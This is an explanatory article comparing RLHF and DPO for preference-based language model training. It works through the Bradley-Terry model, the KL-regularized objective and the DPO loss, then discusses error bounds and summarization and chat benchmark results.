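# RLHF and DPO compared: data efficiency and training stability

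## How RLHF and DPO learn from the same preference pairs

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and direct preference optimization (DPO) both train a language model on judgements that one response to a prompt is better than another. Both come late in training, after the model has learned to predict text from a large corpus and, usually, to imitate example responses through supervised fine-tuning. Standard RLHF uses the judgements to fit a second model that scores responses, then trains the language model by reinforcement learning to produce responses that score highly. DPO skips the scoring model and directly adjusts the language model's probabilities for the judged responses.

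Both methods are widely used. OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback* describes an early use of RLHF to summarise Reddit posts. In that work, a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on human comparisons outperformed a 12-billion-parameter model trained only on examples. Lambert's *Direct Alignment Algorithms*, a chapter of a textbook on RLHF, lists Llama 3 Instruct, Tülu 3 and Nemotron 4 340B among the models trained with DPO or a variant of it. Under ideal conditions the two methods have the same solution, but researchers disagree about which learns more from a given set of judgements and which trains more stably. Some favour RLHF on both counts, some favour DPO, and others think the answer depends on the models involved.

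*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2026) notes that people sometimes count DPO as a form of RLHF. The unambiguous name for the method with a separate scoring model is "two-stage RLHF".

### Preference pairs and the reward model

A preference pair consists of a prompt, two responses, and a mark on the response that a judge preferred. The judge may be a person or another model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on language models. When asked who the president of South Africa is, one model answered "Jacob Zuma", while another named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions can change. The annotator preferred the second answer. Each pair counts as one label and records which response the judge preferred, but not by how much or why.

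Developers collect comparisons because comparing two answers is much easier than writing an ideal one, especially for qualities such as tone or harmlessness, where no single response is correct. To learn from comparisons they need an assumption about how choices relate to quality. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives every response y a reward r(y), a single number, and makes the probability of a choice depend only on the difference between two rewards:

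P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(y₁) − r(y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. Two responses with equal rewards each win half the time. A reward advantage of 1 gives a 73% chance of winning, and an advantage of 2 gives 88%. In an equivalent description from *Beyond Reverse KL* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2023), random noise from a Gumbel distribution is added to each reward, and the response with the larger total wins. The assumption is strong because, in its basic form, all annotators share the same rewards, whereas Liu and colleagues stress that real annotators differ in expertise, attention and values.

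Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses, A, B and C, with true rewards 0, 1 and 2. Judges will then prefer B to A 73% of the time, C to B 73% of the time, and C to A 88% of the time.

A reward model is a network that reads a prompt and a response and outputs one number, its estimate of the reward. Developers often build one from a pretrained language model by replacing the final output layer with a layer that produces a single score. They then adjust its parameters to make the recorded choices as probable as possible under the Bradley-Terry model, which means minimizing the average, over all pairs, of

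−log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected))

This is the logistic loss. When the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features, the procedure is ordinary logistic regression on the feature differences between the two responses. For a pair in which C beat A, a reward model that scores the two equally has a loss of log 2, about 0.69, and one that scores C two points higher has a loss of 0.13. Widening the gap further would lower the loss on this pair, but the judge prefers A in 12% of comparisons, and a wide gap makes the loss on those very large. With enough labels, the gap that minimizes the average loss approaches 2.

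Preference labels determine only the differences between rewards. Rewards of 10, 11 and 12 would explain every choice as well as 0, 1 and 2, and no amount of preference data could distinguish them. This is a minor nuisance when fitting a reward model, but DPO depends on it.

### The objective and its solution

Two-stage RLHF trains the language model to score highly on the reward model, but penalizes it for moving away from its starting point. OpenAI's researchers explained that optimizing for the score alone is risky because their reward model was trained on a small amount of comparison data from a narrow range of summaries, and was only a proxy for what people prefer.

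In the vocabulary of reinforcement learning, the language model under training is the policy: for each prompt, a probability distribution over responses. Let π(y) stand for the policy's probability of response y, with the prompt left implicit. The reference policy, π_ref, is the fixed model from which training starts, usually the result of supervised fine-tuning. The objective is to maximize

(average of r(y) over responses from π) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

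Here KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution lies from another:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = sum over all y of π(y) · log(π(y) / π_ref(y))

It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. The coefficient β sets how much each unit of departure costs.

The order of the two distributions matters. The formula above is the reverse KL, which weights each response by how often the policy produces it, so estimating the sum requires samples from the policy. The forward KL, KL(π_ref ‖ π), averages over responses from the reference policy instead. If the reference policy gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, a policy that always answers C has a reverse KL of log(1/0.2), about 1.61. Its forward KL is infinite because it gives no probability to A and B, which the reference policy still produces. A penalty on reverse KL therefore allows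 the policy to concentrate on a few good responses, while a penalty on forward KL forces it to keep some probability on every response the reference policy can produce. Wang and colleagues call these tendencies mode-seeking and mass-covering, and connect mode-seeking with the narrower range of outputs that several groups have observed after RLHF.

With β = 1, leaving the reference policy unchanged gives an average reward of 0.7 and no KL penalty, so the objective is 0.70. Always answering C gives a reward of 2 but a penalty of 1.61, so the objective is 0.39. The best policy lies between these two. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), the paper that introduced DPO, derives this policy using an argument from earlier work.

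Put both terms of the objective under one average and divide by β. The quantity to maximize is then the policy's average of r(y)/β − log(π(y) / π_ref(y)). This equals minus the average of

log( π(y) / [π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β)] )

That is nearly a KL divergence. The one obstacle is that the values in square brackets do not sum to 1, so they do not form a probability distribution. Let Z be their sum, and divide by it:

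π⋆(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

In terms of this new distribution, the objective equals β log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π⋆). The first term does not depend on the policy, and the second reaches its maximum of zero only when π = π⋆. The unique optimum is therefore π⋆, the reference policy reweighted by the exponential of the reward and normalized by Z. For the three responses, the arithmetic is as follows.

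| Response | Reference probability | Reward | Reference × exp(reward) | Optimal probability | log(optimal / reference) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.18 | −1.03 |
| B | 0.3 | 1 | 0.82 | 0.29 | −0.03 |
| C | 0.2 | 2 | 1.48 | 0.53 | 0.97 |

The fourth column sums to Z = 2.79. The optimal policy has an average reward of 1.35 and a reverse KL of 0.32, so the objective reaches 1.03, which is log Z. A smaller β would let the policy move further from the reference. At β = 0.5, the probability of C rises to 0.80. At β = 5, the optimal probabilities are 0.43, 0.31 and 0.26, not far from the reference.

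The policy settles at this optimum because the reward minus the penalty, r(y) − β log(π(y) / π_ref(y)), is 1.03 for each of A, B and C. Moving a little probability from one response to another therefore would not improve the objective.

A language model has too many possible responses to compute Z, so two-stage RLHF approaches the optimum by trial and error. The policy generates responses to a batch of prompts, and the reward model scores them. The training code subtracts β log(π(y) / π_ref(y)) from each score, and a reinforcement learning algorithm raises the probability of the responses that scored higher than expected. In most early systems that algorithm was proximal policy optimization (PPO), which clips its updates to keep them small and trains another network, the critic, to estimate the expected score. *REBEL* (Gao, Chang and colleagues, 2024) lists four large models that PPO holds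 in memory at once: the policy, the reference policy, the reward model and the critic.

### From the objective to the DPO loss

Rafailov and colleagues turned the formula for the optimum around. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(y) = β log(π⋆(y) / π_ref(y)) + β log Z

A reward function determines an optimal policy, and the reward can be recovered, up to a constant, from that policy and the reference policy. The last column of the table lists log(π⋆(y) / π_ref(y)). Adding log Z = 1.03 to each value recovers the rewards 0, 1 and 2.

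Z is still unknown, but it cancels because the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between the rewards of two responses to the same prompt. Both rewards contain the same β log Z, so subtracting one from the other removes it. For C and A, the difference is 0.97 − (−1.03) = 2, which is the true gap. The cancellation depends partly on using reverse KL as the penalty, which makes the constant a separate term in the reward. Wang and colleagues show that with other divergences the constant is inside another function, and removing it takes a further argument that works for only some of them.

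For any policy, then, the implicit reward of a response is β log(π(y) / π_ref(y)). Rafailov and colleagues put implicit rewards into the logistic loss where the reward model's scores used to be:

−log σ( β log(π(preferred) / π_ref(preferred)) − β log(π(rejected) / π_ref(rejected)) )

This is the DPO loss. Computing it requires only the log-probabilities that the policy and the reference policy give to the stored responses. Restricting rewards to this form loses nothing, at least for comparisons. Rafailov and colleagues prove that there is exactly one implicit reward in each set of reward functions that differ only by a constant for each prompt and so predict the same choices. In the example, that reward has the values −1.03, −0.03 and 0.97.

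At the start of training, the policy equals the reference policy, every implicit reward is zero, and the predicted chance of each choice is 50%. Each step then raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, by an amount that depends on how wrong the current prediction is. At the optimum, a label "C over A" has a weight of 0.12 and a label "A over C" has a weight of 0.88. The labels occur in the proportion 88 to 12, so their effects cancel and the policy stops changing.

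One step in the derivation assumes that some setting of the language model's parameters produces π⋆, since training cannot reach π⋆ otherwise. Rafailov and colleagues maximize over a "general non-parametric policy class", so the policy can be any distribution. Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, call such a class tabular, as if the model were a table with a free entry for every combination of prompt and response. They point out that real language models have far fewer parameters than such a table has entries, and the equivalence with RLHF can fail when the model cannot produce π⋆.

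A target is realizable if some setting of a model's parameters expresses it exactly; otherwise, the model is misspecified. In Shi and colleagues' comparison, two-stage RLHF relies on a realizable reward, while DPO relies on a realizable optimal policy. If both conditions hold, the pairs are unlimited and the optimization is perfect, both methods arrive at π⋆. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) prove in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* that for unrestricted policies the two optima coincide even when people's choices do not follow the Bradley-Terry model, as long as the best-fitting rewards are finite. Differences in practice must therefore come from departures from these conditions, such as too few labels or a model that cannot express its target.

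### What the methods share and where they part

Two-stage RLHF fits its reward model with the same kind of logistic loss that DPO uses, and DPO is derived from the same KL-regularized objective that RLHF optimizes. The common shorthand that RLHF is the method with a KL penalty and DPO the method with a logistic loss is therefore wrong. Lambert notes a related misunderstanding, that DPO involves no reward model, when the policy in fact serves as one through its implicit rewards. The two methods differ in what the logistic loss trains and in which responses the rest of the training uses.

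| | Two-stage RLHF | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| What the logistic loss trains | A separate reward model | The policy, through its implicit rewards |
| Responses that drive the policy's updates | New samples from the policy | The responses in the stored pairs |
| Role of the KL penalty | Training code computes it on the policy's own samples | It shapes the formula of the loss, but nobody measures it on the policy's samples |
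| Prompts without labels | Usable, since the reward model can score any response | Not usable in the basic method |

Training is offline if it uses a fixed set of preference pairs, and online if judges label new responses from the current policy as it changes. A computation is on-policy if it uses responses sampled from the policy under training, whether or not anyone labels them. Basic two-stage RLHF uses offline labels, but its second stage is on-policy. Basic DPO uses only the fixed pairs throughout training.

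The row on the KL penalty is the least obvious, but the three responses can illustrate it. Suppose the dataset compares only A with B. The DPO loss then depends only on the ratio of the policy's probabilities for those two responses, and it is lowest when B is about 1.63 times as probable as A. Up to rounding, the policies (0.30, 0.50, 0.20) and (0.02, 0.03, 0.95) both satisfy this and have the same DPO loss, but the reverse KL is 0.10 for the first and 1.35 for the second. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) makes the general point that the DPO loss restrains the ratio between the two responses in a pair but does not keep the probability of each close to its reference value. Lambert describes the KL distance in DPO as set by β. That is true of the optimum in the derivation, where the comparisons fix every ratio, but it need not be true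 of a policy that fits a limited set of pairs. In that case, the network and the optimizer determine which of the fitting policies training reaches.

Two-stage RLHF would detect the difference immediately, because 95% of the samples from the drifting policy would be C and each would incur the penalty. But its reward model was not trained on any comparisons that include C, so the score for C is extrapolated, and a score that is too high would draw the policy towards C despite the penalty.

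Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues proposed identity preference optimization (IPO), which keeps DPO's stored pairs and log-probability ratios but replaces the logistic loss with a squared loss that targets a fixed, finite margin between the two responses. REBEL, by Gao and colleagues, samples responses from the current policy, scores them with a reward model, and uses least squares to fit differences in the policy's log-probability ratios to the differences in reward.

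### Data efficiency

Data efficiency is the quality that a method reaches with a given number of preference labels. It does not measure how much computing the method needs or how many responses it generates. In OpenAI's summarization project, PPO ran for 1 million episodes, in each of which the policy wrote a summary and the reward model scored it. Fine-tuning the 6.7-billion-parameter model took about 320 GPU-days, but none of the million scores required a person. A method can therefore use few labels and a lot of computing. Rafailov and colleagues claim that DPO saves computing and engineering effort because it needs no sampling during training and no separate reward model. These savings do not show how many labels DPO needs.

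Labels are often the scarce input, so they should be considered separately. OpenAI hired about 80 contractors for its summarization work and paid them by the hour. Liu and colleagues treat choosing which comparisons to buy on a limited annotation budget as an experimental design problem.

Papers also measure quality in different ways. Shi and colleagues score a policy by its average true reward minus β times its KL divergence from the reference policy, and they analyze how fast the error in the learned reward shrinks as the number of labelled pairs grows. The true reward is available only in theory or in controlled experiments. For summarization and dialogue, Rafailov and colleagues had GPT-4 compare each method's responses with reference responses and reported the win rate, after checking on summaries that GPT-4 agreed with human raters about as often as the raters agreed with one another.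 A win rate doesn't account for drift from the reference policy, so a policy could have a higher win rate than another but a lower score on Shi and colleagues' measure.

In the summarization experiment of Rafailov and colleagues, PPO trained on additional Reddit posts that had no preference labels, and DPO did not use them. Although these posts could be called extra data, they need no labels, so any benefit from them counts in favour of two-stage RLHF under the definition above.

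### Four senses of stability

Claims about stability are harder to compare because writers use "stability" to mean at least four properties, and a method may have one without the others.

In the simplest sense, a training run is stable if it makes progress and does not collapse into useless output. Rafailov and colleagues attribute PPO's instability to noise in its updates. If every sampled response gets a positive score, a naive update makes all of them more likely, and correcting this requires a baseline, an estimate of the expected score. PPO has to learn this baseline, which can be difficult, while the DPO loss doesn't need one. Offline training can also collapse. One of their comparison methods raised the probability of preferred responses and lowered that of rejected ones, without DPO's weighting by how wrong the prediction is. Its summaries of forum posts were mostly the word "when"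 repeated dozens of times.

Stability can also mean getting similar results across learning rates, values of β and implementation details. PPO has a reputation for being sensitive to these settings, and Gao and colleagues cite work that attributes large differences in its performance to seemingly inconsequential implementation choices. DPO can be sensitive too. Lambert finds β easier to tune in DPO than in online reinforcement learning, but recalls that after DPO's release in May 2023, it took people some time to find the data and the surprisingly low learning rates that made it work well.

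Bounded drift means that the final policy can move only a limited distance from the reference. For the exact solution of the objective, Gao and colleagues note that bounded rewards imply a bounded KL. In the three-response example, where the rewards span 2 and β is 1, the probability of any response can change by a factor of at most e², about 7.4. This guarantee no longer holds when the fitted rewards are unbounded. If one of two responses is preferred in every comparison in the data, the DPO loss keeps falling as the gap between their fitted rewards widens. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues show that the optimum then gives the other response a probability of zero, whatever the value of β. Training may still look stable throughout such a run.

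The remaining sense is over-optimization, in which further training raises the learned reward while the quality that people would perceive falls. OpenAI's researchers trained policies with different KL coefficients and had labellers judge the results. Moderate optimization against the reward model improved the summaries, but past a certain point they got worse. Given a Reddit user's post about whether 28 was too old to take up gymnastics, one heavily optimized policy produced a garbled summary full of misspellings and abuse. In DPO the learned reward is implicit, and over-optimization would mean that the policy separates the stored pairs more and more sharply while its own responses deteriorate. Rafailov and colleagues noticed a slight decline late in one of their dialogue runs and asked whether over-optimization was the cause. The training loss keeps improving in either case, so someone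 has to judge new samples from the policy to find out.

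## The case that KL-based RLHF ranks above DPO

RLHF and DPO have the same ideal solution but may need very different numbers of labels to get close to it. The strongest formal argument that two-stage RLHF needs fewer comes from Yun, Kim and colleagues in *Alignment as Distribution Learning*. They analyze three training objectives, which resemble DPO, REBEL and RLHF, and prove an upper bound on the error of each. The bound for the RLHF-like objective can be far smaller than the other two, and they offer this as an explanation of why RLHF typically beats DPO in experiments. In an early abstract, they wrote that the standard RLHF objective lacks theoretical justification. In a later version of the paper, they argue that their theory justifies the objective after a small correction.

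### Preferences as evidence of a target model

The usual account of RLHF begins with a reward and adds a KL penalty as a safeguard. Yun and colleagues begin instead with a target language model, π_target, which gives each response the probability it ought to have. They assume that preferences reveal those probabilities. A judge who compares two responses to the same prompt chooses y₁ with probability

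P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = π_target(y₁)^γ / (π_target(y₁)^γ + π_target(y₂)^γ)

The exponent γ sets how strongly preferences depend on the target probabilities. If y₁ is three times as probable as y₂ under the target, y₁ wins 75% of comparisons when γ = 1 and 63% when γ = 0.5.

This is the Bradley-Terry model again, with γ log π_target(y) as the reward, so π_target(y) is proportional to exp(r(y)/γ). In the three-response example, where A, B and C have rewards 0, 1 and 2, the target probabilities at γ = 1 are 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67. The RLHF optimum at β = 1 was 0.18, 0.29 and 0.53, because it also reflects the reference policy, which favours A.

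Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues presented a precursor to this idea in *A Density Estimation Perspective on Learning from Pairwise Human Preferences* (2023). They showed that, under a family of assumptions about how annotators choose, fitting a reward function to preference pairs models the annotator's implicit distribution over responses. They also warned that a policy can be badly tuned if annotators don't choose by the assumed rule.

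The assumption is less plausible when responses differ in length. Suppose every token has a probability of one half. A 40-token response is then about a million times less probable than a 20-token response, and with γ = 1 the assumption implies that a judge would almost never choose it, however useful the extra text. A small γ reduces this effect. At γ = 0.01, which Yun and colleagues use in one experiment, the longer response would win 47% of the time. But their error bounds have γ² in the denominator, so a small γ makes the guarantees weaker.

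### Three ways to learn the target

Preference maximum likelihood fits the policy directly to the judges' choices, by minimizing the average of

−log σ( γ log π(preferred) − γ log π(rejected) )

The DPO loss has the same form, except that it divides each probability by the reference policy's. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (Çağatan and Akgün, 2025) derives the version without this division, which is the core of simple preference optimization (SimPO), a relative of DPO that has no reference policy. SimPO adds a correction for response length and a target margin between the two responses.

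Preference distillation first fits a reward model r̂ with the ordinary logistic loss. For any two responses, the reward model predicts a choice probability, σ(r̂(y₁) − r̂(y₂)), and the policy learns to match it. A prediction of 80%, unlike a judge's label, gives information about how close the two responses were. REBEL's least-squares fit also uses this information.

Reverse KL minimization also starts from a reward model, which defines an estimated target π̃ proportional to exp(r̂(y)/γ). Sampling from π̃ is impractical because its normalizing constant is as hard to compute as Z. The reverse KL, KL(π ‖ π̃), avoids the problem because it averages over the policy's own responses, and the unknown constant drops out of the optimization. Minimizing it is the same as maximizing

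(average of r̂(y) over responses from π) + γ · H(π)

H(π) is the entropy of the policy, the average of −log π(y), which is larger when the policy spreads its probability over more responses. In practice, Yun and colleagues also subtract the usual penalty, β · KL(π ‖ π_ref). The result is the RLHF objective plus an entropy term, which reduces to the RLHF objective when γ = 0.

### The error bounds

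Yun and colleagues measure error as the forward KL from the target to the learned policy, averaged over prompts. With probability at least 1 − δ, this error is at most a constant times the expression in the last column.

| Objective | Closest established method | Bound on the error |
|---|---|---|
| Preference maximum likelihood | DPO | (C_Π / γ²) · log(\|Π\|/δ) / n |
| Preference distillation | REBEL | (C_Π / γ²) · log(\|Π\|/δ) / n |
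| Reverse KL minimization | RLHF | log(\|Π\|/δ) / n + (C_R / γ²) · log(\|R\|/δ) / n |

Here n is the number of labelled pairs, and all three bounds shrink in proportion to 1/n. Π is the set of policies training could produce, and R is the set of functions the reward model could express. The theory treats both sets as finite, and the logarithm of a set's size measures how much there is to learn to pick out the right member.

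C_Π and C_R are coverage coefficients. The labelled responses come from some sampling distribution, often the model as it was before preference training. The logistic loss makes a policy's predictions accurate on average over that distribution, but the target may give high probability to responses that are rare in the data. Suppose the data contain C 2% of the time, while the target produces it 67% of the time. An error in the reward of C weighs about 33 times as much under the target as in the data. C_Π is the largest such factor for any policy in Π. C_R is the largest factor only over policies that correspond to some reward function in R. The theory assumes that Π contains all of those policies, so C_R cannot exceed C_Π.

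Some invented numbers illustrate the difference. Suppose n = 100,000, γ = 1, C_Π = 50 and C_R = 10. Suppose also that rewards are much simpler than policies, with log(|Π|/δ) = 1,000 and log(|R|/δ) = 100. Ignoring constants, the bound for preference maximum likelihood is 50 × 1,000 / 100,000 = 0.5, while the bound for reverse KL is 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02. Preference maximum likelihood would need 2.5 million labels to reach the same bound. But if the reward functions were as numerous as the policies and had the same coverage coefficient, the reverse KL bound would be 0.51, slightly worse than the bound for preference maximum likelihood.

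Preference distillation also uses a reward model, but C_Π remains in its bound because it compares the policy with the reward model only on pairs of responses from the data. Two policies can agree on all of those pairs and differ on responses that the data rarely contain, so the bound must cover the worst such policy in Π. Reverse KL compares the policy with π̃ over every response the policy might give to a prompt, and its loss reaches zero only if the two distributions are identical on that prompt. The policy may still match π̃ on the training prompts but not on new ones, which accounts for the term log(|Π|/δ)/n. Coverage of responses therefore matters only while fitting the reward model, where it enters the bound as C_R, which is smaller than C_Π. The remaining policy term depends on prompts alone, so in principle extra prompts without labels could reduce it.

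Distillation can recover part of this advantage. When its response pairs come from a base model that already resembles the target, Yun and colleagues' bound uses a coefficient C₀ for that base model instead of C_Π, and becomes proportional to C₀ log(|Π|/δ) + C_R log(|R|/δ). A good base model makes C₀ small, but C₀ still multiplies the complexity of the whole policy class.

### How much the bounds establish

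A smaller upper bound does not imply a smaller error, because preference maximum likelihood might do far better than its guarantee. Only a lower bound, a proof that the method needs at least a certain number of labels, could rule that out. Yun and colleagues prove no lower bound, so their theorems are consistent with the ranking but do not prove it.

The omitted constants are also very large, and they grow exponentially with the range of log-probability ratios that the theory allows. Even in the three-response example, where the target makes no response more than 7.4 times as probable as another, the explicit constant in the proof for preference maximum likelihood is about 300,000. The coverage term for reverse KL has a constant of similar size. With the invented numbers above, neither bound would be useful for predicting the actual error, and the comparison concerns only how the bounds scale.

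The scaling favours reverse KL only if rewards are easier to learn than policies. Yun and colleagues defend this assumption by citing the common belief that checking an answer is easier than producing one. They add that developers often build a reward model on the frozen layers of the fine-tuned language model, which leaves few parameters to learn. But not all reward models are built this way. Gao and colleagues, for example, gave each policy a reward model of the same size in their summarization experiments. The theory assumes that such a reward model still has less to learn than a policy, but this is an empirical question.

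The theorem for reverse KL also requires that the policy can express π̃ exactly and that the optimizer finds the exact minimum. If the policy cannot express π̃, the loss cannot reach zero, and the step that removed C_Π from the bound no longer holds. A real run of PPO is noisy and stops early, so it would not find the exact minimum even if the policy could express π̃.

Finally, all three theorems set β to zero, so the objective with the best guarantee has an entropy term but no KL penalty towards the reference policy. That makes it an odd basis for a claim about KL-based RLHF. Yun and colleagues regard the entropy term as a necessary fix for how plain RLHF behaves as labels accumulate.

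### Whether plain RLHF underfits or collapses

With β fixed, more labels improve the reward model but do not remove the reference policy's influence on the optimum. In the three-response example with γ = 1, the forward KL from the target to the β = 1 optimum is about 0.05, even with unlimited data. Yun and colleagues call this underfitting. Lowering β as the reward model becomes more reliable weakens the reference policy's influence, but as β approaches zero, the policy puts all its probability on the response with the highest reward. At β = 0.1, C has 99.99% of the probability, and the forward KL rises to 3.2.

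A well-chosen β between these extremes may come close. In the example, β = 0.7 gives probabilities of 0.10, 0.24 and 0.67, almost the same as the target. This works because the logarithms of the reference probabilities happen to be nearly linear in the reward, which there is no reason to expect across thousands of prompts. Yun and colleagues ran a simulation with ten prompts and ten possible responses, training on between 32 and 65,536 preference pairs and choosing the best β for each method at every sample size. RLHF's error levelled off above zero, while reverse KL's error kept falling towards zero. The simulated judges fit the assumption about the target model, so the simulation confirms the derivation but is not evidence about human judges.

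The entropy term changes the optimum to one proportional to

π_ref(y)^(β/(β+γ)) · exp( r(y) / (β+γ) )

As β goes to zero, the influence of the reference policy disappears, but γ keeps the reward from concentrating the policy on a single response. The policy instead approaches the target, exp(r/γ).

Even if the complaint is right, it doesn't favour RLHF over DPO. DPO has the same optimum under ideal conditions, and Yun and colleagues say in their early abstract that DPO inherits the problem. Whether collapse is a fault also depends on the purpose of training. Someone who wants the best available answer to a question may welcome a policy that always gives C.

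Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) make the clearest argument for preserving the proportions of people's preferences in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*. They imagine a restaurant chain that wants to know whether customers prefer a vegan dish to a spicy meat dish by 90% to 10% or by 20% to 80%. A model that reports only the majority's choice would hide the proportions the chain needs. They show that the KL penalty distorts these proportions even when the reward model represents preferences perfectly. If the reference policy gives two responses equal probability and 60% of people prefer one of them, the optimal policy at β = 0.05 gives that response 99.97% of the probability.

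Xiao and colleagues derive the same kind of entropy term as the remedy. They trained two models with PPO and measured the KL divergence between each policy and the preferences of its reward model. Adding the entropy term reduced the divergence from 1.16 under standard RLHF to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B, and from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B. The new objective directly targets this divergence, so the result shows that the method works as intended, but not that people prefer its responses.

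Removing the KL penalty, as the theorems do, has worked poorly in practice. Çağatan and Akgün trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using a reward model and an entropy term but no reference policy. All three models quickly over-optimized at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, at which KL-penalized RLHF remained stable. The 2.8-billion-parameter model over-optimized even at a twentieth of that rate, and none of its six entropy settings produced a better policy than supervised fine-tuning. The smallest model improved at a tenth of the original rate, but it did equally well without the entropy term.

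They attribute the failure to the entropy term's inability to pull the policy back toward the reference policy. The KL penalty does this by growing as the policy drifts, whereas the entropy term rewards responses more the less probable they are under the policy. To test this explanation, they reversed the entropy term's sign, which prevented over-optimization in the smallest model but not in the 2.8-billion-parameter one. They ran each configuration with a single random seed, and their entropy term, unlike the theorem's, is divided by response length. Even so, the experiments come close to the case most favourable to the theory, and in them the KL penalty, which the theorems omit, kept training stable.

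### The summarization results

Yun and colleagues kept the KL penalty in their own experiments. They trained Pythia models with 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on the TL;DR dataset of Reddit posts. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with human-written references for 600 test posts. The table shows the reverse KL from the starting policy and the average win rates over three random seeds, which have standard deviations between 0.5 and 1.5 points.

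| Method | Win rate, 2.8B (%) | Win rate, 6.9B (%) | Reverse KL, 2.8B | Reverse KL, 6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 47.3 | 55.6 | 64.4 | 54.5 |
| Preference maximum likelihood | 49.1 | 59.0 | 31.4 | 24.2 |
| REBEL | 71.0 | 82.5 | 25.7 | 29.8 |
| Preference distillation | 73.8 | 83.9 | 28.4 | 29.1 |
| RLHF with PPO | 72.0 | 82.0 | 24.9 | 24.4 |
| RLHF with an entropy term | 73.0 | 84.0 | 25.9 | 24.1 |

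RLHF beat DPO by about 25 points at both sizes, far more than the variation between seeds, and drifted less than half as far from its starting point. DPO therefore did worse on both parts of the objective the two methods nominally share.

The experimental results match the ranking of RLHF above DPO but not the theorems in detail. Preference maximum likelihood and preference distillation have the same basic bound, but distillation scored 25 points higher. Reverse KL has the smallest bound but did no better than distillation. The extended bound for distillation partly explains these results, because the experiments generated new responses from the current policy for distillation instead of using the stored pairs. The entropy term, the theory's main correction to RLHF, added one or two points. Its coefficient was 0.01 and the KL coefficient was 0.05, so the experiment tested a slight adjustment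 to RLHF rather than the objective in the theorem.

The training conditions also differed. DPO made one pass through the preference data in about three hours on four A100 GPUs. RLHF and REBEL ran for a million episodes, roughly eight and a half passes over their prompts, and took about two and a half days on the same hardware. Yun and colleagues report that they could not reproduce the published REBEL results with one pass. If data efficiency is measured only in labels, the extra computing does not count against RLHF. But it is unclear whether DPO, whose settings came largely from earlier studies, would have benefited from comparable effort. Yun and colleagues also sampled at a temperature of 0.1 for DPO and preference maximum likelihood, and at 0.7 for the other methods, so the results reflect differences in sampling as well as training.

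The cause of the difference in drift between the two methods without a reward model is also uncertain. Yun and colleagues attribute the lower KL of preference maximum likelihood to its penalty on the policy's own samples. But that method also used a third of DPO's learning rate and batches eight times as large, so it made about an eighth as many updates per pass. Either change could have reduced the drift. Halving the KL at both sizes raised the win rate by only two to three points, so drift alone is unlikely to explain DPO's deficit.

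Gao and colleagues ran the same task with the same family of models and found a smaller gap. Their DPO policies had win rates of 53.7% and 68.4% at the two model sizes, against 67.4% and 77.6% for PPO, although they took the 77.6% figure from another group's work. PPO still leads, but by only 14 and 9 points. Most of the change at the larger size comes from a better DPO result, 13 points above Yun and colleagues' result. A weak DPO baseline therefore explains part of RLHF's lead in Yun and colleagues' table.

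### The chat results

The ranking is less clear in general conversation. Yun and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on UltraFeedback, a dataset of varied prompts, with a separate public reward model. Language models judged the responses on three benchmarks: MT-Bench, which gives a score, and AlpacaEval 2.0 and Arena Hard, which give win rates. One version of AlpacaEval corrects for the advantage of longer answers.

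| Method | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval, length-controlled (%) | AlpacaEval, raw (%) | Arena Hard (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 8.10 | 29.6 | 28.7 | 26.8 |
| DPO | 8.32 | 44.7 | 43.9 | 45.1 |
| Preference maximum likelihood | 8.30 | 53.2 | 50.4 | 46.5 |
| REBEL | 8.17 | 52.0 | 45.0 | 39.8 |
| Preference distillation | 8.18 | 54.5 | 46.9 | 41.9 |

DPO beat REBEL on MT-Bench and, by five points, on Arena Hard, but lost to it on AlpacaEval. Preference maximum likelihood, which has the weaker guarantee and no reward model in its loss, had the best raw AlpacaEval and Arena Hard results. Yun and colleagues left both versions of RLHF out of the table because the new one differs from the old only by an entropy term, so the chat experiment does not test RLHF against DPO. It does show that a method close to RLHF in summarization can lose its lead over DPO elsewhere.

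### Reward model or reinforcement learning

REBEL helps separate the possible causes of DPO's deficit in summarization. It has no critic or clipped updates, yet Yun and colleagues found it within about a point of PPO at both model sizes, and Gao and colleagues found it slightly ahead. PPO's critic and clipped updates therefore cannot account for the 25-point gap. REBEL and PPO both use a reward model to score new responses from the policy.

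Gao and colleagues also trained an iterative version of DPO, which samples pairs of responses from the current policy and uses the reward model to choose the winner. It keeps the logistic loss and needs no further human labels. At 2.8 billion parameters, it raised the win rate from DPO's 53.7% to 63.1%, about two-thirds of the way to PPO's. At 1.4 billion, it raised the win rate from 42.7% to 47.2%, half of the way to PPO's 51.7%. REBEL, which uses the size of the reward difference where iterative DPO uses only its sign, reached 70.2% with the larger model and 55.1% with the smaller. Much of the benefit thus came from having the reward model judge new responses, and some of the rest from using the size of the reward difference.

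The same group got similar results on chat. They sampled five responses per prompt from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and used the reward model to select the best and worst. DPO trained on these pairs reached 44.9% on length-controlled AlpacaEval and 34.0% on Arena Hard, while one iteration of REBEL on the same pairs reached 48.3% and 34.5%. The gap was small once both methods were trained on the starting model's own responses, ranked by the reward model.

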